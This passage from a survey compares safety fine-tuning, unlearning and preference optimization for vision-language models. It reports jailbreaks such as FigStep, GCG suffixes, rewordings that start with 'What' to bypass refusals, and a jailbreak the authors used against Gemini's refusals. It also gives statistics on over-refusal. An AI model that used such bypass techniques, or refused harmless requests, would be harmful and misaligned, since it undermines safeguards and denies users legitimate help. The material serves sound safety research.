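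Hu and colleagues then built a test without the leak. For some items, GPT-4o wrote a harmful question and a matching image description, then rewrote the question until it sounded innocent, and an image generator created the picture. Other items started from existing photographs. After GPT-4o filtering and a manual review, 2,241 image-question pairs remained. In one, the image shows drugs and syringes, and the question asks about getting fast results "with this equipment".

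The next table shows the share of safe answers, so higher is better. Llama Guard judged the first two tests, and GPT-4o judged VLSBench, where both refusals and warnings count as safe.

| Model and training | FigStep's question set | VLSafe | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 50.6% | 25.3% | 6.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, text-only safety data | 96.4% | 99.6% | 14.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VLGuard | 99.2% | 96.0% | 21.3% |
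| Qwen2-VL-7B, original | 87.2% | 77.5% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, text-only safety data | 98.8% | 99.9% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, VLGuard | 100% | 99.2% | 78.4% |

On the tests that leak, text-only training does as well as VLGuard. On VLSBench, VLGuard is ahead by 7 points on LLaVA and 11 on Qwen. The choice of model matters far more, since Qwen scores 57 points higher than LLaVA with the same VLGuard data. A stronger model probably recognizes the syringes and works out what the question means, while LLaVA often doesn't.

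The Qwen scores may overstate the benefit of both kinds of training, because every VLSBench pair is harmful and a model that warns about everything would score perfectly. Ding and colleagues tested the same model on MSSBench, which pairs each question with two images, one that makes a plain answer fine and one that makes it risky. VLGuard raised Qwen's accuracy on the risky cases from 5% to 62% but lowered its accuracy on the harmless ones from 99% to 64%. Some of VLGuard's success on VLSBench therefore probably comes from general caution.

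Zong and colleagues had reported that text-only safety data barely helps against FigStep, reducing the attack's success rate only from 90.4% to 87%. The two teams used different text data and judges, and probably different tests, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the 96.4% above. In the example Hu and colleagues print from FigStep's question set, the written question repeats the picture's content, whereas a standard FigStep message only asks the model to fill in a list. Ding and colleagues used a neutral message and got results in between. Text-only training cut FigStep's success rate from 50% to 3.6% on LLaVA-1.5-13B, but only from 38.8% to 30.6% on InternVL2.5-8B. Text-only training can therefore carry over to words inside images, but not reliably.

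### Do the examples need to be harmful?

Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, asked whether safety data has to be about safety. They first altered VLGuard by swapping the harmful pictures for random harmless ones, replacing the detailed refusals with one stock sentence, or removing the harmless questions. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, each version cut the success rate of MM-SafetyBench, an attack that puts harmful keywords in images, from 96.4% to under 0.2%, while FigStep's success rate stayed at zero. The one clear exception among the four models they tested was a LLaVA model built on Llama 3, which still answered 38.4% of FigStep prompts when the pictures were swapped.

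Both attacks hide the harmful content in text inside the image. The experiment therefore can't show that picture content is unimportant when the danger comes from a photo of an object, the case VLSBench was designed for.

Next, Wang and colleagues dropped the harmful requests and used 2,000 harmless questions about medical images, replacing each answer with "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with your request". They added 5,000 ordinary examples, so refusals made up 28.6% of the data. The loss on the refusal examples had the same form as L_safe but left out the full stop and the end-of-answer marker, so that training didn't determine how the answer continued.

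| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MM-SafetyBench success | FigStep success | Harmful XSTest questions refused | Harmless XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.4% | 100% | 75.5% | 92.0% |
| VLGuard | 0.2% | 0.0% | 96.5% | 77.2% |
| Refusals to harmless medical questions | 5.6% | 0.2% | 82.0% | 90.4% |

The model mostly refused the harmful requests, often giving a relevant reason that appeared nowhere in its training data, and its scores on image questions did not drop sharply. If it had only learned to refuse 29% of the time at random, the attacks would still have worked about 70% of the time and those scores would have fallen sharply. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model could already recognize harm but had learned from instruction tuning to comply with anything that came with an image. This fits the finding by Liu, Shang and colleagues that correcting LLaVA's hidden states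 restores its refusals without any training.

After tuning, the 7B model answered 88.4% of questions in one ordinary instruction set, down from 100%. This is probably because many of the medical questions asked for image descriptions, and tuning made the model less likely to answer such requests.

Training on random refusals also stops working when they are rare. Wang and colleagues repeated LLaVA's full instruction tuning with refusals making up 2% of the data, or about 13,000 examples, and FigStep still succeeded 99.4% of the time. When Zong and colleagues mixed only 2,000 VLGuard refusals into the same stage for the same model, FigStep's success rate fell to zero. Both teams counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, so the numbers are reasonably comparable. Random refusals don't teach the model which requests to refuse, so they have to be common enough to shift its behavior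 overall. Harmful examples do teach this, and a few thousand are enough. Curated harmful data is therefore unnecessary for a short extra round of tuning, but necessary for anyone who wants to mix a little safety data into a large training run.

### Writing out the reasoning

Replacing stock refusals with better answers might make a model less likely to refuse too readily. Ding and colleagues kept VLGuard's images and requests but had a larger model, InternVL2.5-78B, write new answers for the 2,000 unsafe examples. Each answer analyzes why the input is unsafe before giving a safe response. They also built a dataset, MIS, in which every example has two images. For example, images of a bedroom and a small camera are harmless separately but together can suggest secret filming.

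To make the MIS dataset, a language model wrote harmful requests involving two objects, replaced the objects' names with phrases such as "the object in the image", and toned down the wording. An image generator drew the objects. People and GPT-4o then sorted the results by whether the text still sounded dangerous. Pairs with dangerous-sounding text became the 4,000 training examples, and pairs with neutral text became the 2,185 main test items, so the test is harder than the training data. The MIRage method fine-tunes a model on the 4,000 examples with written-out reasoning, plus 500 ordinary examples.

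Here are the results for InternVL2.5-8B on MSSBench. The last column is the unweighted average of the other two, and a model that treated both situations alike would score about 50%.

| Training | Correct in harmless situations | Correct in risky situations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.7% | 3.0% | 51.3% |
| VLGuard | 63.3% | 60.3% | 61.8% |
| VLGuard with reasoning | 88.3% | 35.4% | 61.9% |
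| MIRage | 87.7% | 40.0% | 63.8% |

Ding and colleagues present the reasoning as a fix for over-refusal. The models answer far more of the harmless questions but also miss more of the risky ones, so the average hardly changes. On Qwen2-VL-7B it fell from 63.2% to 57.1%. Rewriting VLGuard's answers seems to have made the models less cautious without making them much better at telling harmless questions from risky ones. That may still be a good trade-off, since most people who upload a photo mean no harm.

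MIRage has stronger results on other tests. It cut InternVL's attack success rate (ASR) from 84.5% to 0.2% on the harder part of the MIS test, although the training and test items were produced by the same procedure. On SIUO, an outside test in which harmless text and a harmless image combine into something unsafe, the share of safe answers was 24.9% for the original model, 64.2% for VLGuard with reasoning and 71.3% for MIRage.

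MIRage also needs little ordinary data. With λ at 0.125, its average over five ability benchmarks rose from 60.5% to 61.3%, and with no ordinary examples it stayed at 60.5%. This is probably because a reasoned answer has to describe the images correctly before it reaches a verdict, so L_safe, like L_general, helps preserve general ability.

The reasoning in *MSR-Align* refers to written safety rules, so a developer could in principle check an answer against the rule it relies on.

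All of this assumes that a model acts on its own reasoning. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. It tested VisionReasoner, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, on the BBQ-V visual test. The model's reasoning supported refusal on 64.5% to 68.1% of requests, depending on the system prompt, but fewer than 1% of its final answers were refusals. The mismatch was specific to that test, but it means evaluators should grade the answer as well as the reasoning.

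### Threatening pictures without safety labels

*Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on pictures of threatening scenes. The training data is unusual for this family because it contains no harmful requests, refusals or safety reasoning. The method builds on the idea that a model can absorb a character from its training data. Other researchers had found that narrow training on bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make a language model behave badly in general. Yang and colleagues hoped that threatening pictures would have the opposite effect and make a model wary.

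GPT-4o-mini turned abstracts of AI safety papers into descriptions of ominous scenes, with details such as dark rooms, warning lights and surveillance cameras. An image generator then produced 700 pictures from these descriptions. Each picture was paired with six neutral questions, such as "What does this image show?", and GPT-4o-mini wrote factual answers. A filter removed questions with words like "dangerous" or "threat", since these would have suggested how to interpret the picture. The model was trained on the resulting 4,200 question–answer pairs with the ordinary instruction-tuning loss, without an L_safe term.

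| Model and training | FigStep ASR | SPA-VL ASR | Average ASR over three tests | Ordinary questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, original | 32.4% | 45.3% | 38.8% | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VLGuard | 3.8% | 28.5% | 14.4% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, threatening pictures | 5.6% | 22.6% | 14.2% | 2.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 78.4% | 65.5% | 68.7% | – |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VLGuard | 8.8% | 42.6% | 24.0% | 12.7% |
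| LLaVA-1.5-7B, threatening pictures | 14.2% | 32.5% | 23.8% | 1.8% |

The method and VLGuard have nearly the same average attack success rate (ASR), though VLGuard does better on FigStep and worse on SPA-VL. They differ much more in how often the trained models refuse ordinary questions. Those questions come from MM-Vet, a general ability benchmark, so the low refusal rates don't show how the model handles harmless questions that sound dangerous.

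Yang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into separate features. One feature, associated with words like "warning" and "refuse", became more active after training. Strengthening it in the original model lowered ASR by 18 points, and removing it from the trained model raised ASR by 14. This is decent evidence that the training increased something like caution, but it doesn't establish that the threatening content of the pictures caused the increase.

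The evidence on that point is indirect. Pictures in any of 12 visual styles worked about equally well, so style isn't the cause. When GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet or Gemini 3 Pro wrote the scene descriptions instead of GPT-4o-mini, the pictures looked less consistently threatening and the effect was weaker. FigStep's success rate on Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 35.6% to 12.0% with GPT-4o-mini, but only to between 22% and 29% with the other models. These models also wrote the answers, so the pictures may not fully explain the difference.

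The missing experiment would ask the same neutral questions about harmless pictures, such as kitchens and parks. Zong and colleagues found that ordinary image tuning weakens refusals, which suggests that harmless pictures wouldn't work. However, their models started as language models with no image training, and a short extra round of tuning on a finished LVLM could have a different effect. The comparison between GPT-4o-mini and the other models needed only 60 pictures per run, so a control with 60 harmless pictures would take little effort.

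## Unlearning harmful knowledge

Unlearning trains a model to stop giving certain answers, whereas safety fine-tuning shows it how to answer a harmful request. Researchers first developed unlearning to remove the influence of particular training data, such as private records, without retraining the whole model. For safety, the aim is to remove harmful answers and keep everything else.

### The forget term and the retain term

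Most unlearning methods minimize a loss with two parts:

L = L_forget + γ · L_retain.

L_retain covers ordinary examples, and γ weights it much as λ weights L_general in safety fine-tuning. L_forget covers unsafe examples but doesn't require a safe answer for the model to imitate.

The simplest forget term, gradient ascent, lowers the log-probability of a harmful answer. Log-probability has no lower limit, so training can keep changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving the answer, which may ruin the model. Two losses developed for text-only models are designed to avoid this.

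Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles the model's internal processing of unsafe inputs:

L_forget = average of ‖M(x) − c · v‖².

M(x) is the hidden states that the model computes for an unsafe example x in a few chosen layers, v is a random vector, and c sets the length of the target vector. If training succeeds, unsafe examples all produce roughly the same meaningless vector, which leaves later layers little information for generating a harmful answer. The matching retain term keeps the hidden states for ordinary examples close to those of the original model.

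Negative preference optimization (NPO) works on the answers. It is a version of direct preference optimization (DPO) that uses only the rejected answer. Let r be the probability that the model now gives its former harmful answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. Then

L_forget = average of −(2/β) · log σ(−β · log r),

where σ is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β is a constant. This simplifies to (2/β) · log(1 + r^β), which approaches zero as the answer becomes unlikely. The pressure on the answer's log-probability is 2r^β/(1 + r^β). It starts at 1, and with β = 0.6 it falls to about 0.12 once the answer is a hundred times less likely than before. Under gradient ascent it would still be 1.

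### Fine-tuning and unlearning on the same data

*Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao et al., 2025) compares the two approaches using VLGuard, starting from a flaw in the dataset. More than 80% of VLGuard's harmless questions begin with "what", while every question that begins with "share" is one the model should refuse. A model can therefore reach a low loss by learning to answer questions that begin with "what" and refuse those that begin with "share", without judging their content.

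LLaVA-1.5-7B learned something similar from mixed fine-tuning on VLGuard. It refused nearly every unsafe test question as written. When the researchers reworded each question once to begin with "What", the model answered about a quarter of them unsafely. With three such rewordings per question, at least one got an unsafe answer for 55% of the questions, and with more rewordings the figure approached 90%. Rewordings that didn't begin with "What" had little effect, so the extra attempts alone can't explain the result.

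The shortcut also made the model refuse harmless requests such as "Share the drink type in the image". Blanking out "What" in unsafe questions made refusal much more likely, and blanking out "Share" in harmless requests made it less likely.

A LLaVA model trained on SPA-VL's preference data had different trigger words. "Please" is rare in that dataset, and rewording unsafe requests once to start with it raised ASR from about 12% to nearly 30%. "What", which bypassed the VLGuard model's refusals, made this model refuse more, raising its refusals of harmless questions from 39% to 79%. Balancing the two words in VLGuard would therefore fix the problem only for that dataset.

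The forget set consisted of VLGuard's unsafe questions, and the retain set combined VLGuard's harmless examples with LLaVA's ordinary tuning data. RMU used each unsafe question with a harmful answer from LLaVA, while NPO was changed from its usual form to use only the question. Training tended to be unstable with the unlearning losses alone, so the researchers added the ordinary instruction-tuning loss to L_retain.

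Unlearning is described as "label-free", meaning that the model isn't trained on example refusals. Someone still has to sort the questions into unsafe and harmless, and for RMU another language model had to pick out the most harmful answers.

The next table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The last column is the unweighted average of four image-question benchmarks.

| Training | ASR, original wording | ASR, three "What" rewordings | Harmless questions refused | Harmless questions refused, "Share" wording | General ability |
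|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.25% | 90.27% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 64.1% |
| Unsafe training data filtered out | 65.66% | 90.72% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 64.4% |
| VLGuard, mixed fine-tuning | 0.23% | 54.98% | 4.48% | 91.76% | 64.3% |
| NPO | 2.49% | 12.92% | 2.51% | 11.69% | 63.3% |
| RMU | 1.29% | 10.18% | 1.25% | 7.56% | 62.9% |

Unlearning does far better than fine-tuning once the wording changes, although fine-tuning does slightly better on the original wording. Giving an attacker three attempts exaggerates the increase in attack success rate (ASR) for every model, but the difference is still large with a single rewording, where ASR was 24.66% after fine-tuning and 5.06% after unlearning with RMU. The 13B model showed the same pattern.

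The SPA-VL test may matter more to ordinary users, because its questions come from outside VLGuard and don't use trick wording. The fine-tuned model refused 68.68% of the harmless questions, while RMU refused 18.11% and the original model 14.72%. On the unsafe questions, the fine-tuned model and RMU had similar ASRs, at 14.34% and 17.73%.

Chen, Yao and colleagues ran both stages of LLaVA's training data through a version of Llama Guard that reads images as well as text, deleted whatever it flagged and retrained the model, but this barely improved its safety. Zong and colleagues had recovered some safety with a text-only filter, but they measured it mainly on written requests.

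The study also tried GCG, an attack that searches for a string of tokens to append to a request. ASR was 5.54% after fine-tuning and 2.26% after RMU. But the study optimized the string on the original LLaVA, using a single image and question. An attacker with access to the weights would optimize it against the defended model, so these low rates are weak evidence of robustness.

RMU's small loss of general ability seems avoidable. Using a random tenth of the unsafe data returned average ability to 64.3%, but raised the attack success rate to 7.51% on the original wording and 22.12% after three rewordings.

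### Irrelevant answers in place of refusals

The two approaches also produce different kinds of safe answer. Here is how LLaVA-1.5-7B responded to VLGuard's unsafe questions in their original wording.

| Training | Unsafe | Irrelevant | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.25% | 30.09% | 5.66% |
| VLGuard, mixed fine-tuning | 0.23% | 0% | 99.77% |
| NPO | 2.49% | 46.42% | 51.09% |
| RMU | 1.29% | 93.96% | 4.75% |

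Almost all of the safe responses from models trained with RMU are answers that don't address the question, because RMU's loss scrambles the hidden states without teaching the model a specific replacement answer. Models trained with NPO refuse about half the time, perhaps because the language model's original refusals resurface once the harmful answer becomes less likely.

The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was instructed to label answers "irrelevant" if they were vague, badly written or nonsensical, and it counted every other answer that wasn't a refusal as unsafe. These criteria didn't include whether an answer was harmful, so a clumsy answer containing dangerous information could count as safe, and a clear warning that stopped short of refusing could count as unsafe. The 93.96% figure also doesn't distinguish fluent but off-topic answers from gibberish.

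An irrelevant answer works as well as a refusal against someone looking for bomb instructions. It may be slightly better, since it reveals less about what triggered the defense. For other users it is worse. Someone who asks about self-harm needs a response that recognizes the problem, and someone who asks an innocent question that resembles a harmful one will probably conclude that the model can't read the picture. Developers also lose a simple way to monitor the model, because irrelevant answers are harder to count in logs than refusals. Irrelevant answers seem acceptable as a fallback, but not as a model's normal response to a sensitive question.

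They also complicate the comparison of over-refusal. "Share" still appears only in the forget set, so RMU could learn to give irrelevant answers to any question that begins with it. A count of refusals misses such answers, so the 7.56% for harmless "Share" questions is only the minimum fraction that RMU spoils. The benchmark scores show that RMU doesn't affect most ordinary questions, but those questions don't use the suspect wording. Running the same judge on the harmless "Share" questions would show how many RMU spoils.

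### Unlearning from text alone

A forget term can also be combined with a refusal for the model to copy. In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) did this with text alone, using the method that Ye and colleagues list as TextUnlearn. They argue that image-text training data can cover only a few of the possible combinations of pictures and words. But all input ends up in the language model's space, so if the language model learns not to write harmful text, it shouldn't matter how the request arrived.

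Their loss has three terms:

L = −0.5 · L_harm + L_refusal + L_utility.

L_harm is the usual training loss on a harmful answer, and the minus sign makes training increase this loss. L_refusal trains the model to reply "I cannot assist with this". L_utility is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions on normal questions have moved from the original model's. Training changes only small matrices added to the language model. The harmful examples came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of text conversations, and the normal ones from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

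For comparison, the same unlearning was run on images with FigStep, and ordinary safety fine-tuning with either FigStep or the larger and more varied JailBreakV. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for LLaVA-1.5-7B, as judged by Llama Guard. Jailbreak in Pieces uses images whose vectors resemble those of forbidden objects.

| Training | Harmful written requests | Jailbreak in Pieces | JailBreakV subset | Training hours |
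|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.2% | 75.7% | 37.5% | – |
| Unlearning, text only | 6.0% | 7.5% | 1.8% | 2.2 |
| Unlearning, FigStep | 11.1% | 28.5% | 21.0% | 14.7 |
| Fine-tuning, FigStep | 15.1% | 61.1% | 38.2% | 13.7 |
| Fine-tuning, JailBreakV | 9.8% | 7.9% | 6.8% | 14.3 |

Text-only unlearning did best on all three tests and took about a sixth of the time. Accuracy on ordinary image questions stayed at about 68%, but answers to TruthfulQA got somewhat worse, falling from 0.49 to 0.31 as scored by a model that predicts human preferences.

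Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that adding images to unlearning brings no benefit. The table doesn't support that broad a claim, because the text and image runs used different harmful data. FigStep, used for image unlearning, is small and contains only pictures of text. Plain fine-tuning on the more varied JailBreakV data nearly matched text-only unlearning on Jailbreak in Pieces. The researchers attribute the gap to coverage, but they didn't run unlearning with JailBreakV. The two FigStep rows are a better comparison, and they show unlearning beating fine-tuning by a wide margin.

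*One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren et al., 2026) repeats the text-only method with the same loss weights on three models that connect images to language in different ways. ASR on FigStep was below 5% for all three, whether measured by refusal-phrase matching or by Llama Guard, which supports the original finding. The paper then tests harmful requests drawn as 90 new pictures in 11 styles, including role play and other languages. It reports that these recovered up to 58–69% of the suppressed behavior, but elsewhere gives a rate of 19.2% for the same kind of attack. The two figures probably differ because phrase matching counts a nonsensical answer as a successful attack and Llama Guard usually doesn't. Even the lower figure suggests that the FigStep result was too optimistic.

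Unlearning from images carried over to text less well. After unlearning training on harmful image requests, LLaVA gave unsafe answers to 10 of 72 written requests on the same topics (13.9%), down from 36.1%. Balaji and colleagues reduced this to one unsafe answer (1.4%) with CrossInf, which updates only the parts of the network that it estimates most affect how the model handles the other type of input. The share of answers without a refusal phrase rose slightly, from 40.3% to 43.1%, so many of the safe answers were again not refusals.

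*Stochastic Meta-Unlearning* (2026) prepares the language model so that the effects of a few text-only unlearning steps carry over once the model is part of an LVLM.

### Forgetting a concept and forgetting a harmful answer

*Single Image Unlearning* (SIU, 2024), which surveys often list beside these methods, has a different aim. It uses one training image to remove a model's ability to recognize a chosen visual concept. An extra term in its loss limits damage to the rest of the model. Its benchmark has 20 concepts with 50 images each. The method suits people who don't want a model to identify them in photographs. It doesn't teach the model to refuse harmful requests, and a model that no longer recognizes a weapon may even fail to detect that a question about it is dangerous.

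In *SafeEraser*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out that a name or short phrase can identify a concept, but harmful knowledge usually takes a sentence or a passage to express. Their benchmark has 3,000 images and 28,800 question–answer pairs. LLaVA-1.5-7B generated the harmful answers and people checked them, so the forget set contains answers the model would produce.

Four methods cut ASR on new harmful questions from 64.5% to below 2%: gradient ascent alone, two versions of it that add a retain term, and a method called preference optimization, which trains the model to give set refusals. The side effects for LLaVA-1.5-7B were severe.

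| Method | Harmful questions refused | General ability | Harmless look-alikes refused | Look-alikes refused, with Prompt Decouple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.4% | 64.4% | 0% | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 15.3% | 100% | 28.5% |
| Gradient ascent, ordinary loss on retained data | 0% | 26.1% | 100% | 28.0% |
| Gradient ascent, divergence term on retained data | 0% | 37.7% | 100% | 28.9% |
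| Preference optimization | 100% | 63.7% | 100% | 30.3% |

The look-alikes pair a question from the forget set with a harmless image. All four models failed on every look-alike, so they had learned to react to the question and ignore the image. The label "refused" can't be quite right for the first three methods, since those models never refused a harmful question and mostly produced meaningless text. The measure presumably counts any failure to answer.

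Prompt Decouple adds these look-alikes to the training data, with the original model's answers as targets. This simple fix lowers the failure rate to about 30%, which is still far too high for a product. It also raises general ability for every method, from 26.1% to 50.7% in the second case.

Preference optimization is the only method here that keeps the model's general ability. It doesn't train the model against any harmful answer, so it is in effect safety fine-tuning. The advantage Chen, Yao and colleagues found for unlearning therefore depends on the forget loss and careful retention, and doesn't extend to unlearning in general.

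Gradient ascent can easily go wrong if the loss weights are poorly chosen. When Chen, Deng and colleagues raised the forget weight from 0.5 to 1.5 and lowered the weights on retained and look-alike data from 0.75 to 0.25, accuracy on ScienceQA fell from 48.7% to zero. The attack success rate did not improve either, rising slightly from 0.5% to 1.8%.

### Whether the knowledge comes back

If unlearning removes knowledge, a little retraining shouldn't restore it. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests this with faces. Qwen2.5-VL-3B is first trained to forget three public figures and keep seven others. It is then retrained on 1% of the images of the forgotten people, roughly a dozen pictures, with answers from the original model.

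In the table, a face is forgotten if the model fails to name it and retained if the model names it correctly. MMUnlearner updates selected weights, and HFRU changes only the vision encoder.

| Method | Forgotten, before retraining | Forgotten, after retraining | Retained, before retraining | Retained, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 22.67% | – | 81.14% | – |
| RMU | 54.00% | 22.33% | 40.57% | 73.86% |
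| NPO | 99.67% | 99.67% | 4.71% | 1.71% |
| MMUnlearner | 100.00% | 99.67% | 86.86% | 85.86% |
| HFRU | 99.67% | 84.33% | 99.14% | 99.86% |

Retraining on a dozen images returned RMU to the level of a model that had never unlearned anything. NPO appears perfectly robust because it had already lost the faces it was supposed to keep, leaving little to recover. MMUnlearner resisted retraining much better than RMU, and its unlearning failed only after retraining on half of the forget set.

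RMU failed even without retraining. Its forgetting rate dropped from 54.00% to 20.67% when Lin and colleagues added a vague hint, such as that the man was a veteran football coach. Retraining on unrelated pictures did not restore the forgotten faces for any method and mostly damaged the retained ones.

These results come from one small model and a face-naming task. *Safety Mirage* used RMU with a different goal and an extra term to stabilize training, so its safety might last longer. But the face results are a good reason to test whether it does, particularly for models with public weights, which anyone can retrain.

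A broader comparison shows how hard it is to measure recovery. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten methods on a privacy benchmark in which the model learns a set of personal profiles and then has to forget some of them. It combined results from retraining, compression to 4-bit weights, jailbreaks and other attacks into one robustness score between 0 and 1. Gradient ascent scored highest at 0.881, but the model's general usefulness score fell from 0.421 before unlearning to 0.066. The researchers note that a model that can barely answer anything will look robust.

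The combined score also can't show whether RMU or NPO removed the profiles. RMU scored 0.760 and NPO 0.757, almost the same as the 0.759 scored by the model that had not unlearned anything.

Text-only models provide more direct evidence about dangerous knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) evaluated Llama-3.1-8B after unlearning on WMDP, a test of knowledge relevant to biological and cyber attacks. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy after modest retraining. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), a Llama 2 model treated with NPO also recovered quickly, though the forgotten material was harmless. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that a few related examples fully restored the knowledge removed by methods similar to RMU, while unrelated examples did not.

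According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), existing unlearning methods mostly change the directions along which hidden states vary most, and retraining easily reverses those changes. Changes along directions with less variation last longer, and a method that targets them allowed less recovery on WMDP. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) instead adds a training stage after unlearning. Added to RMU, this stage reduced recovery after both harmful retraining and ordinary instruction tuning, but slightly lowered general ability. Both methods were developed on text-only models, which have no image input through which forgotten knowledge could return.

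## Preference optimization on paired answers

Preference optimization gives a model both an answer to copy, as safety fine-tuning does, and one to avoid, as most unlearning methods do. Each training example has an image, a question and two answers, one marked as better. The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model to favor the better answer.

### The loss on one example

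Suppose a user uploads a photo of a stranger at a bus stop and asks where she lives. The better answer, y⁺, declines to help locate a private person. The worse answer, y⁻, guesses a neighborhood from the street sign. For either answer, let

r(y) = log [p(y | image, question) / p_ref(y | image, question)].

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, and p_ref is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. So r(y) is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The loss is

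L_DPO = −log σ(β · [r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]),

where σ is the sigmoid function and β is a constant, often about 0.1. At the start both values of r are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the guess, the difference in r is 1.39, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.626.

The frozen copy keeps the model near its starting point. The loss scores each answer relative to the copy, and its gradient shrinks as the gap between r(y⁺) and r(y⁻) grows. With a larger β, the gradient shrinks after a smaller change, so the model stays closer to the copy.

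The loss depends only on the relative likelihood of the two answers, so it also falls when both become less likely, as long as the likelihood of the worse one drops faster. The model may then give a third answer that nobody checked. Some teams add a small amount of the ordinary fine-tuning loss on y⁺ to prevent this. AdPO and adversary-aware DPO, which Li and colleagues also class as preference methods, apply DPO to altered images.

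### SPA-VL and what the pairs need to contain

In *SPA-VL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues used models to build 100,788 preference items. They listed 53 subcategories of harm and searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, with six keywords for each. Google's Gemini wrote an easy question about every image. Most of these questions began with "what" or "how", so the team had Gemini turn each one into a harder question and a provocative statement. They used a jailbreak to get past Gemini's refusals.

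Twelve models supplied the answers. For each question, the team drew two answers from models with different safety ratings, with help from the safety classifier MD-Judge. GPT-4V then chose the better answer based on harmlessness and helpfulness. It judged each pair in both orders, because models tend to favor an answer for its position. In a sample, people agreed with 94% to 98% of GPT-4V's choices.

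MD-Judge rated 42.2% of the rejected answers and 11.7% of the chosen ones unsafe, so at most 42.2% of the pairs match a safe chosen answer with an unsafe rejected one. Most of the rest train the model on answer quality, and a few train it to prefer a harmful answer.

Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO and with PPO, an older method that first trains a separate reward model on the pairs and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the reward. The table shows attack success rates (ASR) on MM-SafetyBench and on written requests with a suffix that demands compliance. HelpEval is the share of comparisons the model won against GPT-4V's answers.

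| Training pairs | MM-SafetyBench, DPO | MM-SafetyBench, PPO | Suffix requests, DPO | Suffix requests, PPO | HelpEval, DPO | HelpEval, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.94% | 19.94% | 99.62% | 98.85% | 24.12% | 19.00% |
| 1,000 | 18.75% | 18.75% | 96.73% | 98.46% | 35.65% | 28.61% |
| 5,000 | 4.46% | 10.27% | 40.00% | 85.77% | 42.86% | 48.54% |
| 10,000 | 2.53% | 4.32% | 6.54% | 17.50% | 40.85% | 67.60% |
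| 30,000 | 0.60% | 0.74% | 0.00% | 3.27% | 45.72% | 52.09% |
| 90,000 | 1.49% | 0.45% | 0.00% | 2.12% | 50.63% | 71.04% |

Training on 1,000 pairs had almost no effect, whereas Zong and colleagues got large effects from 2,000 refusals, perhaps partly because few of the pairs had a clear safety contrast. Nearly all of the safety gain came within the first 30,000 pairs. The slight rise in unsafe answers for DPO at 90,000 pairs is only about six out of 672, so it is probably noise. PPO needed more data than DPO to become safe but ended up more helpful.

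The team also varied which models supplied the answers, with about 10,000 pairs each time.

| Source of the answers | Written requests, ASR | With suffix, ASR | MM-SafetyBench, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three safest models | 32.50% | 65.38% | 9.67% |
| Five fairly safe models | 14.81% | 35.00% | 6.55% |
| Five least safe models | 9.04% | 60.77% | 6.70% |
| All twelve models | 0.58% | 6.54% | 2.53% |

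Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model needs to train on both good and bad answers. A model can't learn what to avoid from a pair of safe answers. That seems right, but the number of models changes along with the mix, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a wider range of safety from that of a wider range of writing styles.

Training the projector along with the language model also helped a little. With 30,000 pairs, ASR on MM-SafetyBench was 0.60% with the projector trained and 1.64% with it frozen, while results on written requests hardly differed.

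These tests say little about over-refusal, which was high when Chen, Yao and colleagues tested a LLaVA model trained on SPA-VL.

### Separate scores for safety and helpfulness

A single label per pair combines two judgments, helpfulness and safety. If one answer is a curt refusal and the other is useful but slightly risky, the label doesn't record which one decided the preference. *Safe RLHF-V* therefore labels the two separately in its dataset, BeaverTails-V. Safety scores run from −3 to 3, with 0 or 1 for a bare refusal and 2 or 3 for an answer that warns the user and explains the danger. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026), which reuses the dataset, reports about 30,000 training pairs. The title of *Safe RLHF-V* refers to human feedback, but its description of the labeling cites evidence that GPT-4o matches human annotators, which suggests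 that GPT-4o supplied at least some of the labels.

The method trains two scoring models. The reward model R learns from the helpfulness labels. The cost model C learns from the safety labels, with an extra term that makes its score positive for unsafe answers and negative for safe ones. Reinforcement learning then looks for

the highest average R(y), subject to C(y) ≤ 0.

In practice the training maximizes R − μ · C, where μ is a penalty weight that changes along the way:

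μ ← μ + α · (average C − b), kept between 0 and μ_max.

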